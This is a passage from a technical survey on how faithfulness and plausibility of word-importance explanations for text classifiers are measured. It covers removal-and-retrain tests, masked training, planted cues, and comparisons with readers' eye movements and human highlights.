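The same objection applies to comprehensiveness and the sufficiency gap. Deleting words can leave text that no one would write, such as "The plot is thin the acting is". If the classifier's confidence then drops, the cause may be the loss of an important word or the broken sentence.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this version of the objection is too weak. For one particular trained model, they argue, the output clearly changed because someone removed the words. Their own objection is based on people's expectation that importance scores show what the model learned from its data. They imagine a model that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To explain its output for "superb", a researcher replaces the word with a mask token,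 a placeholder for missing text, and compares the two outputs. The training data contained no mask tokens, so the model's output for one depends largely on its random starting values and the designer's settings. The importance score for "superb" is therefore the difference between a learned output and a nearly arbitrary one.

To measure how much the method of removing words matters, Hase and colleagues trained ten copies each of two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa, on two datasets, deleted the same random words in five ways, and recorded how far accuracy fell. It fell least when they substituted a mask token or stopped the model from attending to the missing positions. Replacing each missing word's vector with zeros lowered BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences by up to 10 percentage points more than mask tokens did. Filling the gaps with words predicted by another model was regularly more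 than 10 points worse than the best method. Because the missing words were the same throughout, these differences come from the method of removal. Comprehensiveness scores from papers that remove words differently may therefore not be comparable.

Their remedy was to add, for every training text, a copy with the same label that kept a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets, but raised accuracy on texts with missing words by up to 22.9 points. How the words were removed then hardly mattered.

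The faithfulness scores changed greatly. The table gives some of them in percentage points of probability, averaged over several highlight lengths. Random search, the simplest method here, tries many random highlights and keeps the one that scores best on the test itself. Anchors searches for a set of words that nearly always preserves the output when the other words vary.

| Dataset and score | Method | Ordinary training | Training with reduced texts |
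|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, sufficiency gap (lower is better) | LIME | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| | Anchors | 11.9 | 31.0 |
| | Random search | −1.5 | 15.4 |
| BoolQ, comprehensiveness (higher is better) | LIME | 52.0 | 36.3 |
| | Anchors | 29.9 | 15.5 |
| | Random search | 55.8 | 31.6 |

SNLI consists of sentence pairs and BoolQ of yes-or-no questions about a passage. On SNLI, random search could find a few words that kept ordinary models at full confidence, but not models trained on fragments. Hase and colleagues conclude that ordinary models make the tests too easy, since it takes little to push their confidence to 0 or 1 on unfamiliar inputs. The ranking of the methods also changed. On the SNLI sufficiency gap, Anchors beat LIME by 8 points with ordinary training but lost by 4 points with training on fragments. The objection can therefore affect which method a researcher recommends.

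### Retraining after removal

An older way to avoid testing a model on unfamiliar masked texts is to train a new model on them. Hooker and colleagues devised this method, called ROAR (remove and retrain), for images in 2019. A researcher masks the words that an explanation method ranks highest, say the top 10% in each text, and trains a new model on the masked dataset. If those words were important, the new model should perform worse than one trained on texts with 10% of the words masked at random.

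Redundant cues also make this test unreliable. In "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation of a model that used only "great" would mark only "great". Once "great" is masked, the retrained model learns to use "liked" and performs as well as before, so the faithful explanation appears to have failed. In *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) fix this with Recursive ROAR, which recomputes the importance scores with each retrained model before masking the next 10%. If the model has switched to "liked", a faithful method will rank "liked" highly, and the next step will mask it.

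They summarise the result in one number. Let $r$ be the share of words masked, $b(r)$ the performance with random masking and $p(r)$ the performance when masking follows the importance scores. The score is the area between the two curves, divided by the area for an ideal method that destroys all the information at once:

$$\text{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - p(r)\big)\,dr}{\int_0^1 \big(b(r) - b(1)\big)\,dr}$$

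A score of 0 or less means the method did no better than chance. Madsen and colleagues applied the test to RoBERTa and an LSTM on eight datasets. The LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text word by word, had one layer of attention weights. They did not test attention on RoBERTa, which has many sets of attention weights and no single agreed way to combine them. The table gives RACU in per cent for SNLI and for SST, a set of film-review sentences.

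| Method | SNLI, LSTM | SNLI, RoBERTa | SST, LSTM | SST, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.5 | – | 15.7 | – |
| Gradient | 18.7 | 50.7 | 7.6 | 26.1 |
| Gradient×Input | −10.7 | 41.0 | 28.0 | 18.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | −13.9 | 56.7 | 37.8 | 32.9 |

Integrated Gradients was the best method for RoBERTa on SNLI and worse than random for the LSTM on the same data. No method was best in every case, and Madsen and colleagues conclude that researchers have to measure faithfulness for each model and task. Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient, and their results rarely justify the extra computation.

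They also found attention weights to be much sparser than the gradient-based scores. On SNLI, the LSTM's attention was both the sparsest explanation and the most faithful by this test. On SST, it was again the sparsest, but its faithfulness score was less than half that of Integrated Gradients. The trade-off between sparsity and faithfulness evidently depends on the task, even when the model type and method are the same.

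Because retraining produces a new model each time, the test evaluates a method on a type of model and a dataset. It can't confirm that a particular explanation is true of the model a hospital or bank is using, a serious drawback that Madsen and colleagues acknowledge. The test also requires training many models, which takes a lot of computation when they are large.

Masking can also leak the label. If "bad" is strong evidence for a negative label, the method masks it in negative reviews, where it supports the label. The reviews that still contain "bad" are then mostly positive, and the retrained model can learn that "bad" signals a positive label. On one synthetic question-answering task, performance rose slightly as masking increased. According to Madsen and colleagues, this leak can make a method look less faithful than it is but never more faithful, so a good score is still informative.

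### Training the model on masked text

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, also prepare one model for missing words, but extend the approach to any number of them. When training the model on a task, they leave half of each batch of texts intact. In each of the other texts, they mask a random selection of words, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100% of the text. Researchers can then mask words in the model's input without retraining it.

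On 16 datasets, RoBERTa trained with masking performed as well on intact texts as it did with ordinary training, though a few training runs on synthetic tasks were unstable. When every word was masked, the models trained with masking matched a rule that always outputs the most common label, while ordinarily trained models did worse than the rule. This is clear evidence that ordinary training had not prepared them for masked text, since a model should at least match the rule even when it has no information.

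A model trained on randomly masked texts might still be unprepared for texts whose most important words are masked. Madsen and colleagues therefore compared the model's internal vectors for the two kinds of text, using a statistical test for unusual inputs. Masked texts passed consistently only when training had included random masking. Passing means that the test found no sign that the texts were unfamiliar to the model, which does not prove that they were familiar.

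They then repeated the removal test without retraining. These results are for film-review sentences. The score is the area between the random curve and the method's curve, in per cent, without the division used in RACU.

| Method | Signed scores | Sizes only |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input | −3.7 | 7.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 31.8 | 13.7 |
| Masking one word at a time | 51.6 | 16.6 |

Keeping the sign more than tripled the score of the simplest masking method, for the reason shown in the earlier "thin" example. A search for the masking order that most damages performance did even better, scoring 56.4.

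Masking methods were generally the most faithful, which Madsen and colleagues expected because their model can handle masks. Their reasoning is plausible, but the comparison is partly circular. Masking one word at a time computes its scores with the same operation that the test uses, and the search optimises the test score directly. These are the best explanations if the test correctly measures what the model relies on, but they would share any error in the test, and no score from the same test would reveal it.

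Developers also can't apply masked training to a finished model. They have to train the model this way, and it may then behave differently from an ordinary one. A classifier trained on sentences with missing words may learn to rely on more of the words in each sentence, so an explanation can be faithful to this classifier but uninformative about a normally trained one. Madsen and colleagues' method therefore suits developers who are willing to deploy the model trained with masking.

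### Agreement and validity

The idea has since become part of a definition. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, call a set of importance scores faithful if it meets two conditions. Agreement means that the scores predict what happens when someone intervenes on the model, for example by masking a word. If the scores imply a change of $\hat\Delta$ in the output and the observed change is $\Delta$, then

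$$|\Delta - \hat\Delta| \le \xi$$

for some tolerance $\xi$ chosen in advance. Validity means that training prepared the model for interventions of that kind. The definition applies to the logit, but probabilities will do for an illustration.

In the film-review example, removing "but" and "superb" separately has effects of 0.15 and 0.30, and their sum, 0.45, can serve as the predicted effect of removing both. The observed drop was 0.55, so the scores are faithful for this intervention with a tolerance of 0.10 but unfaithful with a tolerance of 0.05. They also lack validity unless the classifier was trained on sentences with gaps.

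Agreement is stricter than comprehensiveness, which gives a high score to a large drop whether or not the word scores predicted its size. It also exposes a limit of additive word scores. For the classifier that needs either "great" or "liked", removing one word has an effect of 0 and removing both has an effect of 0.45, but two scores of 0 can't add up to 0.45. The best compromise gives each word 0.15, which is off by 0.15 for each of the three possible removals. If the tolerance is smaller than that, no list of additive scores is faithful to this classifier, and a faithful explanation has to describe the rule in some other form.

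The definition doesn't specify the tolerance or the permitted interventions, so two researchers can apply it to the same scores and reach different verdicts. But they would at least have to state their choices, which papers that report only a comprehensiveness score often don't. The paper comes from a company, Guide Labs, and describes its own model, Steerling-8B. The definition suits this model well because it was trained from the beginning to generate text by filling in masked words. Most current language models are trained to predict the next word instead, without masks. For them, validity would have to come from further training, or perhaps from instructions that explain what a redaction mark means, a possibility that Madsen, Reddy and Chandar mention.

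### Higher scores without better explanations

A developer can obtain good scores without trying to make explanations faithful. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) shows how to dramatically inflate a model's comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test texts. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it. The method works because it is usually easy to tell whether an input is a complete text, a highlight alone, or the text left after a highlight is removed.

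Suppose, for example, that the film-review classifier has a third label, "mixed". Its developer trains it to answer "mixed" with near certainty whenever a few words are missing, and to be nearly certain of its leading label whenever most words are missing. The classifier works exactly as before on complete reviews, and a gradient method, which runs the model only on the complete review, returns the same scores. But the comprehensiveness of {but, superb} rises from 0.55 to about 0.90, and its sufficiency gap falls from 0.10 to about −0.10. The comprehensiveness of a highlight that contains only "The" and "is" also rises to about 0.90.

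Hsia and colleagues study deliberate manipulation of scores, but the results of Hase and colleagues suggest that similar distortions happen by accident. On BoolQ, random search scored 55.8 for comprehensiveness after ordinary training, compared with 31.6 after training on reduced texts. A developer who compared the two models by this score would choose the ordinarily trained one, even though its reactions to missing words are less meaningful.

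Hsia and colleagues also inflated the scores of EVAL-X, a test that uses a separate model trained on reduced inputs, with a simple method that hides the label in the choice of words. Jacovi and Goldberg found the same weakness in select-predict models. Training on reduced inputs makes the test inputs familiar to the model, but a highlight can still carry information through its position or pattern.

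Comparisons between models are unreliable even without these problems, because models differ in how far their confidence can fall. The film-review classifier gives the full sentence 0.90 and an empty text 0.50, while another classifier might give 0.99 and 0.05. If an explanation finds all the evidence and removing it lowers each classifier's confidence to its empty-text value, comprehensiveness is 0.40 for the first and 0.94 for the second. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, no method reached a comprehensiveness of 0.03 on BoolQ, where the model itself performed poorly. The scores may be low because the model had little to explain, rather than because the explanations were bad.

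Dividing by the drop for an empty text, much as RACU does with performance, would make both of these scores 1. This works less well when an explanation separates evidence for the label from evidence against it. Removing "but" and "superb" lowers the first classifier's output to 0.35, below its value for an empty text, so the normalised score is 0.55 / 0.40, or 1.38. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar found the same effect on real film reviews, where the search for the most damaging order reached a RACU of 187%. Masking only the supporting words pushed the model towards the wrong label, which is worse than having no information. For this reason, they also report the undivided score. The safest approach is to compare several explanation methods on one model, with random scores as a baseline, and to treat any comparison between models as tentative.

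### Planted cues

Experimenters can also test explanation methods in cases where the right answer is known. They plant a cue in the training data, check that the model has learned to rely on it, and see whether the method finds it.

To do this with film reviews, one could insert the meaningless word "zib" into a tenth of the training reviews and label all of these positive. A model trained on them should learn that "zib" means positive. To check this, one could insert "zib" into negative reviews that the model hasn't seen. If the model then labels nearly all of them positive, the cue controls the output, and a faithful method should rank "zib" first in those reviews. This check resembles a removal test, but the model has seen many reviews both with and without "zib", so neither version is unfamiliar. As with the director's name, the correct highlight does not overlap with a human one.

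In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) used this kind of design with cues planted in real text-classification datasets. They concluded that a method's faithfulness depends on the model and the task. Madsen, Meade and colleagues reached the same conclusion with Recursive ROAR, which plants no cues and rests on different assumptions. Because the two tests are so different, their agreement is stronger evidence against a general ranking of explanation methods than either result alone.

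A planted cue can also be used to check the tests themselves. Madsen, Meade and colleagues tried Recursive ROAR on an artificial problem designed by Hooker and colleagues. Each example is a list of 16 numbers, of which only the first four carry information about the label, and those four are redundant with one another. Performance should therefore collapse once all four are gone. With a simple linear model's weights as the importance scores, Recursive ROAR reproduced the ideal curve exactly. The original ROAR did not, because it fixed the order of removal at the start. This confirms that recomputing the scores solves the redundancy problem when the informative features are known, although this setup is much simpler than a transformer processing a review.

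Madsen, Meade and colleagues consider planted cues the most valid of the earlier tests they review, but they doubt that the results extend beyond the cue. A model may process a review containing "zib" quite differently from a normal one. It can rely on "zib" alone, but in a normal review it may have to combine "thin", "but" and "superb". A method's success at finding an isolated, overwhelming cue is therefore only weak evidence of how it divides credit among several ordinary words.

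Failing such a test is more informative than passing it. If a method can't find a word that decides the label by itself, there is little reason to trust it with subtler cases, at least for the same type of model. A developer who worries about a specific shortcut, such as directors' names, can plant a similar one in a copy of the training data, train the same type of model on that copy, and discard the methods that miss the planted shortcut.

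## Comparisons with eye movements

Comparing an explanation with gaze data measures its plausibility to people, whereas planted cues test it against what the model relies on. Brandl and colleagues compared gaze with several kinds of importance scores and described a three-way trade-off between sparsity, faithfulness and agreement with gaze. They found that the scores that did best in a test of faithfulness were sparse and agreed poorly with readers' gaze. This fairly describes the scores they compared, but it doesn't show that sparsity makes an explanation more faithful. Much of the agreement with gaze also has little to do with the reasons for an output.

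### The readers and the models

The 12 ZuCo readers did a different task for each set of sentences. They rated the 400 film-review sentences on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive (Ikhwantri, 2024, *Interpreting Reading and Writing Process of Neural Models using Eye-gaze Information*). *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks* (Mouratidi and Poesio, 2025) describes the other two tasks. The 407 Wikipedia sentences came in blocks, so readers knew which relation to look for, and they said whether each sentence contained it. For the 300 sentences of ordinary reading, they only answered a comprehension question after each one.

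Brandl and colleagues compared the readers' total fixation times with scores from three transformers pretrained on large amounts of general text (BERT, RoBERTa and T5) and from BERT fine-tuned on each task. For every transformer, they computed attention flow and, as a simpler alternative, the average of the attention weights in the last layer. They also used layer-wise relevance propagation to compute scores for two small networks trained from scratch: a convolutional network (CNN), which combines neighbouring words in short windows, and a network with a single layer of self-attention.

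The E-Z Reader, a simulation of eye movements that psychologists first published in 1998, served as the standard to beat. It moves a simulated gaze through a sentence and recognises each word in two stages. When the first stage ends, the eyes start preparing to move on, and when the second ends, attention shifts to the next word. The first stage takes roughly

$$t = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2 \ln F - \alpha_3 P$$

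where $F$ is the word's frequency in the language, $P$ is how predictable it is from the words before it, and the constants come from fitting the model to human readers. Letters far from the point of gaze slow the process down, so long words take more time. The E-Z Reader has no information about sentiment or relations. A still simpler baseline scored each word by its rarity in the British National Corpus, a large collection of English texts.

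### How well the scores agree with gaze

Attention flow was competitive with the E-Z Reader. On the film reviews, the E-Z Reader and the rarity baseline both agreed better with gaze than the transformers did, but they had no such advantage on the Wikipedia sentences. Brandl and colleagues found that BERT's correlation hardly depended on its size, fine-tuning or the layer from which they traced the flow. The two small networks did much worse than attention flow, and averaged last-layer attention mostly did worse still.

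The readers saw 48 of the Wikipedia sentences twice, once in ordinary reading and once while looking for a relation, so the two readings differ only in the task. The table gives Spearman correlations with gaze.

| Source of the scores | Ordinary reading | Reading for a relation |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, attention flow | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, attention flow | 0.67 | 0.61 |
| Word rarity | 0.58 | 0.49 |
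| E-Z Reader | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| T5, averaged attention | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Fine-tuned BERT, averaged attention | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| BERT, averaged attention | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| RoBERTa, averaged attention | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The same readers' gaze in the two conditions correlated at 0.72, so BERT's 0.69 is high. Fine-tuning didn't help, which is a little surprising because a model trained to find relations should, if anything, come closer to people who are looking for relations. One possible reason is that attention flow sums up the whole network, most of which fine-tuning changes only slightly. In the last layer, where one would expect the largest change, fine-tuning raised the correlation with task reading from 0.12 to 0.23, but with 48 sentences this is weak evidence.

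BERT's correlation with gaze may be lower for task reading because gaze is noisier in that condition, rather than because the model is closer to ordinary reading. Ikhwantri compared each ZuCo reader's fixation counts with the average of the others and found a rank correlation of 0.62 for ordinary reading and 0.58 for the relation-finding task. When readers agree less, every model's correlation with their average will tend to fall.

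### What word length and frequency contribute

Reading times depend heavily on word properties unrelated to a label. Mouratidi and Poesio summarise decades of eye-movement research showing that readers fixate longer on long words and often skip short ones. Readers also spend less time on common and predictable words, and less on function words such as "the" and "is" than on content words. An importance score that only separates content words from function words will therefore correlate with gaze.

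This effect can be large. In the invented film-review example, excluding the four occurrences of "the" and "is" lowers the correlation between importance scores and reading times from 0.76 to 0.36. "Superb" has both the highest importance score and the longest reading time. "But" has the second-highest importance score, yet the reader spends less time on it than on any other remaining word.

Real data show a similar pattern. When Brandl and colleagues computed correlations within single parts of speech on the film reviews, attention flow reached only 0.12 among proper nouns and 0.16 among nouns and among verbs. The overall correlation is therefore a poor guide to whether a model relied on the same noun as a reader. The E-Z Reader's correlations were much more consistent across parts of speech. The transformers' correlations with gaze were also higher for predictable words than for unpredictable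 ones, and on film reviews they exceeded the E-Z Reader's only for the most predictable words.

On the 48 sentences, the rarity baseline, which uses only word frequencies and no model, matched readers' eye movements better than the attention flow of RoBERTa or T5. Its main error was to overestimate how much readers look at proper nouns, which are rare in the corpus but don't draw attention in proportion to their rarity.

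BERT's agreement, however, can't all come from frequency. Let $r_{ag}$ be the correlation between importance scores and gaze, $r_{fg}$ the correlation between rarity and gaze, and $r_{af}$ the correlation between importance scores and rarity. The correlation that remains after accounting for rarity is

$$r_{ag \cdot f} = \frac{r_{ag} - r_{af}\, r_{fg}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{af}^2)(1 - r_{fg}^2)}}$$

With 0.69 for BERT's flow and 0.58 for rarity, this is at least 0.46 whatever the value of $r_{af}$. With RoBERTa's 0.52 it could be zero. (The calculation treats each figure in the table as a single correlation over all the words, which is an approximation.)

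Mouratidi and Poesio accounted for more of these properties at once by fitting linear models that predict gaze from a word's frequency, its length, whether it is a function or content word, and its surprisal, which measures how unexpected the word is to the language model. Adding BERT's importance scores significantly improved the predictions for unseen data, so the scores contain some information about reading beyond these properties. With attention flow, the predictions explained about half of the variation in gaze.

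It is less clear that this information concerns the output. Among BERT's raw attention weights, those in the first layer, which is furthest from the output, agreed best with ordinary reading, at 0.69, and the agreement generally declined in later layers. The first layer computes its weights from vectors for the separate words and their positions, before these contain any context.

### Whether sparser scores are more faithful

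Brandl and colleagues measured sparsity by entropy. The table gives their averages for the film reviews. The last column converts each entropy $E$ into $2^E$, the number of equally weighted words that would have the same entropy.

| Source of the scores | Entropy (bits) | Equivalent number of words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for all words | 4.09 | 17.0 |
| BERT, attention flow | 3.57 | 11.9 |
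| Human gaze | 3.44 | 10.9 |
| CNN | 2.93 | 7.6 |
| BERT, averaged attention | 2.37 | 5.2 |
| Shallow self-attention | 2.16 | 4.5 |

Gaze is far from sparse, since readers have to look at most of a sentence before they can tell which words matter.

Brandl and colleagues tested faithfulness with a form of input reduction that adds words instead of removing them. They hid all the words from a fine-tuned BERT, revealed them in order of importance and recorded the probability of the correct label at each step. An order scores well if the probability rises early. The CNN and the shallow self-attention network produced the best orders in both tasks. Attention flow, gaze and the E-Z Reader were in the middle, with gaze third in relation extraction.

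Human gaze contains no information about BERT, but it can do well in a test of faithfulness to BERT because words score well if they support the label by themselves, whoever picked them. In the invented example, the two words with the longest reading times, "superb" and "acting", are also the human highlight, which had a smaller sufficiency gap than the classifier's own top two words. In relation extraction, the readers knew what they were looking for, so it makes sense that their gaze picked out useful words.

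For the same reason, the test is a poor measure of faithfulness in the sense used in the other sections. The CNN's scores explain the CNN, but Brandl and colleagues tested them on BERT. A perfectly faithful account of the CNN would fail if BERT relied on other words. The test also tracks the correct label, so when BERT makes a mistake, an ordering of words that reveals the reasons for the mistake scores poorly. The results support the more modest conclusion that two small networks trained on the task picked out words useful for it.

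Brandl and colleagues say in their abstract that their experiment shows lower-entropy attention vectors to be more faithful. Lower entropy can't be the cause, because the test uses only the order in which the scores rank the words. Squaring the four non-zero scores in the film-review example (0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125) and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 0.73, 0.18, 0.05 and 0.05, which lowers the entropy from 1.75 to 1.19 bits. The order doesn't change, so neither does the result of the word-adding test. One could make attention flow as sparse as the shallow network's scores in this way without improving its result on the test.

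Spearman correlation also depends only on order, so low entropy doesn't by itself reduce agreement with gaze either. Scores of exactly zero are an exception, because they tie. If a 17-word sentence has four words with different non-zero scores and 13 with zero, the correlation with gaze can't exceed 0.74, even if the four words are the right ones in the right order. With one non-zero word, the maximum is 0.41. Leaving words out altogether therefore lowers the highest possible correlation, but the reduction is fairly small when four words remain. Careless settings don't explain the CNN's poor agreement, because Brandl and colleagues chose its relevance-propagation settings to match gaze as well as possible.

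Differences other than entropy are more likely to explain the small networks' success. Their scores also differ from BERT's attention flow in the model, training and scoring method. Relevance propagation starts from the logit of a particular label, whereas attention flow uses only attention weights and no label. That difference alone might explain why relevance propagation finds words that support the label, while attention flow finds words that resemble those people look at.

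Averaged last-layer attention would be a good check on whether low entropy indicates a good order for adding words, since it comes from BERT and is sparser than the CNN's scores. If it did badly in the word-adding test, low entropy wouldn't even be a reliable sign of a good order. Brandl and colleagues discuss its agreement with gaze, but not its performance in this test. Abnar and Zuidema found that raw attention hardly agreed with gradients on a sentiment classifier, which gives some reason to expect a bad result. In retraining experiments by Madsen, Meade and colleagues, the sparsest scores were not always the most faithful.

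Brandl and colleagues also suggest that people and pretrained models both solve the task suboptimally, and less sparsely than they could, because habits of ordinary reading constrain them. This may be true of eye movements, but it doesn't follow that it is true of people's reasons for their ratings. A reader who looks at eleven words may base her rating on one of them, and her gaze wouldn't show which.

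### Other scoring methods and another measure of distance

Studies differ on which importance scores best match readers' gaze. Mouratidi and Poesio report that Hollenstein and Beinborn (2021) found gradients agreed with fixation times better than attention did. This fits the results above, where averaged attention did badly and only attention flow did well. Mouratidi and Poesio's own figures for BERT in ordinary reading are close together, at 0.74 for attention flow, 0.69 for first-layer attention and 0.68 for gradients. Morger, Brandl and colleagues, in *A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance*, found that all three correlate strongly with gaze in German, Dutch, English and Russian. Some of the disagreement is probably due to the choice of layers. A review, *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (2025), lists studies that used early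 layers, final layers or several, and that measured similarity in different ways.

Ikhwantri, Putra and colleagues (2023), in *Looking deep in the eyes*, investigated several interpretation methods on reading tasks, and Ikhwantri's thesis sets out such a comparison in detail. It covers LSTMs, CNNs and transformers with four kinds of scores. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

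where $p_i$ is word $i$'s share of the importance and $q_i$ is its share of the fixations. Identical distributions have a distance of 0. Unlike Spearman correlation, this measure depends on the sizes of the scores, and it becomes large when a model gives a lot of importance to words that readers hardly looked at.

Ikhwantri obtained these distances for transformers. In the first question-answering task, the model marked the answer in a sentence. In the second, it chose one of five answers to a question about a film plot of 200 to 250 words.

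| Task | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | LIME | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.667 | 0.712 | 4.028 | 1.385 |
| Relations | 0.779 | 0.829 | 2.825 | 3.002 |
| Marking the answer | 0.800 | 0.922 | – | 0.336 |
| Choosing the answer | 0.489 | 0.469 | – | 0.466 |

On sentiment, LIME was furthest from gaze for transformers and other models, yet it had the best comprehensiveness on most of DeYoung and colleagues' datasets. The models and data differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they don't support the idea that explanations closer to gaze do better in removal tests.

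In the answer-marking task, attention had the smallest distance to gaze but barely distinguished the correct answer from the rest of the text. Its average share was 0.061 for words inside the answer and 0.060 for words outside it. Readers fixated slightly more on words inside the answer, with shares of 0.070 and 0.059, while the shares for gradients were 0.135 and 0.048. Presumably attention was closer to gaze because it was spread as evenly, while the gradients' concentration on the words that mattered increased their distance.

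For sentiment, Ikhwantri also broke importance down by part of speech. Compared with readers' eye movements, the transformer's gradients put more weight on adjectives and less on proper nouns and numbers. If the gradients roughly reflect what the model relies on, this is desirable in a sentiment classifier, because adjectives carry most of the opinion, while a name in a film review takes time to read but seldom determines whether the review is positive.

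Ikhwantri found no general tendency for models to answer correctly more often when their scores resemble gaze. The table below gives the average distance between the models' scores and the duration of readers' first fixation on each word, separately for correct and wrong answers.

| Task and scores | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, LSTM attention | 1.627 | 3.698 |
| Sentiment, transformer attention | 1.673 | 1.274 |
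| Sentiment, transformer gradient | 0.653 | 0.646 |
| Relations, transformer gradient | 0.727 | 0.778 |

The LSTM's attention was much closer to gaze when its answer was right, but the transformer's attention was closer when its answer was wrong. The sentiment results come from only 45 sentences, so the individual averages are uncertain. Still, a user who took a gaze-like explanation as a sign that the answer was right would sometimes be misled.

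### Larger models, and reading with a question in mind

BERT reads a whole sentence at once, whereas most current language models process text from left to right. Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with a left-to-right model, Llama 3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024. They didn't fine-tune either model, but they preceded each sentence with instructions like those the ZuCo readers had received. The table gives correlations averaged over six measures of gaze.

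| Scores | BERT, ordinary reading | BERT, relations | Llama, ordinary reading | Llama, relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention flow | 0.74 | 0.62 | −0.11 | 0.05 |
| Gradient | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.18 |

Llama's raw attention did better, with a correlation of 0.40 for ordinary reading in its second layer, though this was still well below BERT's best. Attention flow, the best method for BERT, was the worst for Llama.

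These results may mean that Llama processes sentences less like a person than BERT does, but they may be due as much to the scoring method. In a left-to-right model, a word can receive attention only from later words, so early words collect more of it regardless of what they mean. Mouratidi and Poesio corrected for this with weights that depend on position, but the correction may not remove the whole effect. Two methods give −0.11 and 0.27 for one model on the same sentences, so neither score simply measures how human-like the model is. Outside researchers can't compute either score for commercial models with private weights. *OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) extends the comparison to the gaze of people reading responses written by language models.

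Gaze may reflect reasons better when people read longer texts with a definite question. *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* studied people who read a passage to answer a question they already had. The attention weights of transformers trained on the same task predicted the reading time of each word. Brandl and colleagues, in contrast, found that training on the task made little difference, perhaps partly because a single sentence leaves a reader little to skip. The scoring method may matter too, since Mouratidi and Poesio cite a 2024 study by Wu and colleagues in which task training increased the agreement between gaze and gradients.

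The passage study also found that readers responded to basic features of the text on first reading and to relevance to the question on rereading. Total fixation time, which Brandl and colleagues used, includes the time spent on both. A high correlation with the total could therefore come entirely from the first reading, when word length and frequency matter most, even if the model and the reader relied on different words to answer.

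## Comparisons with highlighted words

Human highlights record people's reasons more directly than gaze data does. To find out whether plausibility and faithfulness conflict, researchers apply several explanation methods to one trained model and score each method on its overlap with human highlights and on a removal test. Choosing a method involves a trade-off between the two properties if the methods with the most overlap do worst in the removal test, but not if the two rankings agree.

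In the published comparisons, the rankings partly agree, and the top-ranked methods vary from study to study. Agreement is also harder to interpret than it looks, because models rely only partly on the words that people mark.

### Nine methods on three types of network

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020) made the broadest early comparison in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*. They trained a CNN, an LSTM and BERT on e-SNLI, on long film reviews and on tweets labelled for sentiment, then computed nine sets of importance scores for each model.

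Their plausibility measure, mean average precision, ranks the words from highest score to lowest and averages the precision at each word that a person marked. In this report's film-review example, the human highlight is {acting, superb} and the model's scores rank "superb" first and "but" second. If "acting" ranks third, the precision is 1 at "superb" and 2/3 at "acting", for an average of 0.83. Random scores give 0.30 on e-SNLI, 0.08 on the film reviews and 0.57 on the tweets, where people marked about half the words.

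To measure faithfulness, Atanasova and colleagues masked from 0% to 100% of the words in steps of 10%, starting with the highest-scoring words, and calculated the area under the curve of the model's performance. A small area means that performance fell quickly, so lower is better. The table shows some of the results on e-SNLI. A gradient consists of many numbers per word, which they reduced to one score by taking either the length of the gradient vector or the average of its entries.

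| Method | BERT, agreement | BERT, removal | CNN, agreement | CNN, removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×Input, length | 0.624 | 37.1 | 0.580 | 31.6 |
| Gradient, length | 0.615 | 38.0 | 0.600 | 34.2 |
| Masking one word at a time | 0.537 | 55.2 | 0.487 | 54.3 |
| Shapley values | 0.511 | 56.1 | 0.471 | 51.8 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.1 | 0.466 | 56.2 |
| Gradient×Input, average | 0.356 | 57.0 | 0.435 | 47.1 |
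| Random scores | 0.297 | 56.1 | 0.297 | 56.1 |

The same two methods come first on both measures, so on this dataset a developer would not have to choose between plausibility and faithfulness. Across all nine methods, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, calculated from the published scores, is 0.76 for BERT and 0.61 for the CNN. Some lower-ranked methods change order between the two rankings. On BERT, for example, LIME agrees less with people than masking one word at a time does, but it does better in the removal test.

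These correlations are weaker evidence than they appear. Three of the nine methods produce almost the same scores on BERT, and counting them as one lowers the correlation from 0.76 to 0.61. For BERT on film reviews the correlation is 0.80, but hardly any method there beat random scores in the removal test, so the ranking is little help in judging which method is faithful. For the CNN on film reviews the correlation is only 0.13. LIME agreed best with people in that case, but its removal score of 59.1 was clearly worse than the 49.3 for random scores.

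Some of the removal scores look odd. Methods that compute their scores by removing words ought to do well in a removal test, as LIME did in DeYoung and colleagues' tests, but here they often did no better than chance. The result for Shapley values on BERT is identical to the random result, including the standard deviation, and may be a misprint.

Atanasova and colleagues also computed scores for untrained networks with random weights. On film reviews, gradients from an untrained LSTM had an agreement of 0.106 with human highlights, compared with 0.108 after training. On e-SNLI, the figures were 0.41 and 0.50. The result depends on the type of network, since untrained BERT did worse than random scores on e-SNLI. An untrained network has learned nothing about sentiment or logic, so such knowledge can't explain its agreement with the highlights. A plausibility score that beats random scores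 is therefore weak evidence that a model reads as people do, unless it also beats the score for an untrained copy.

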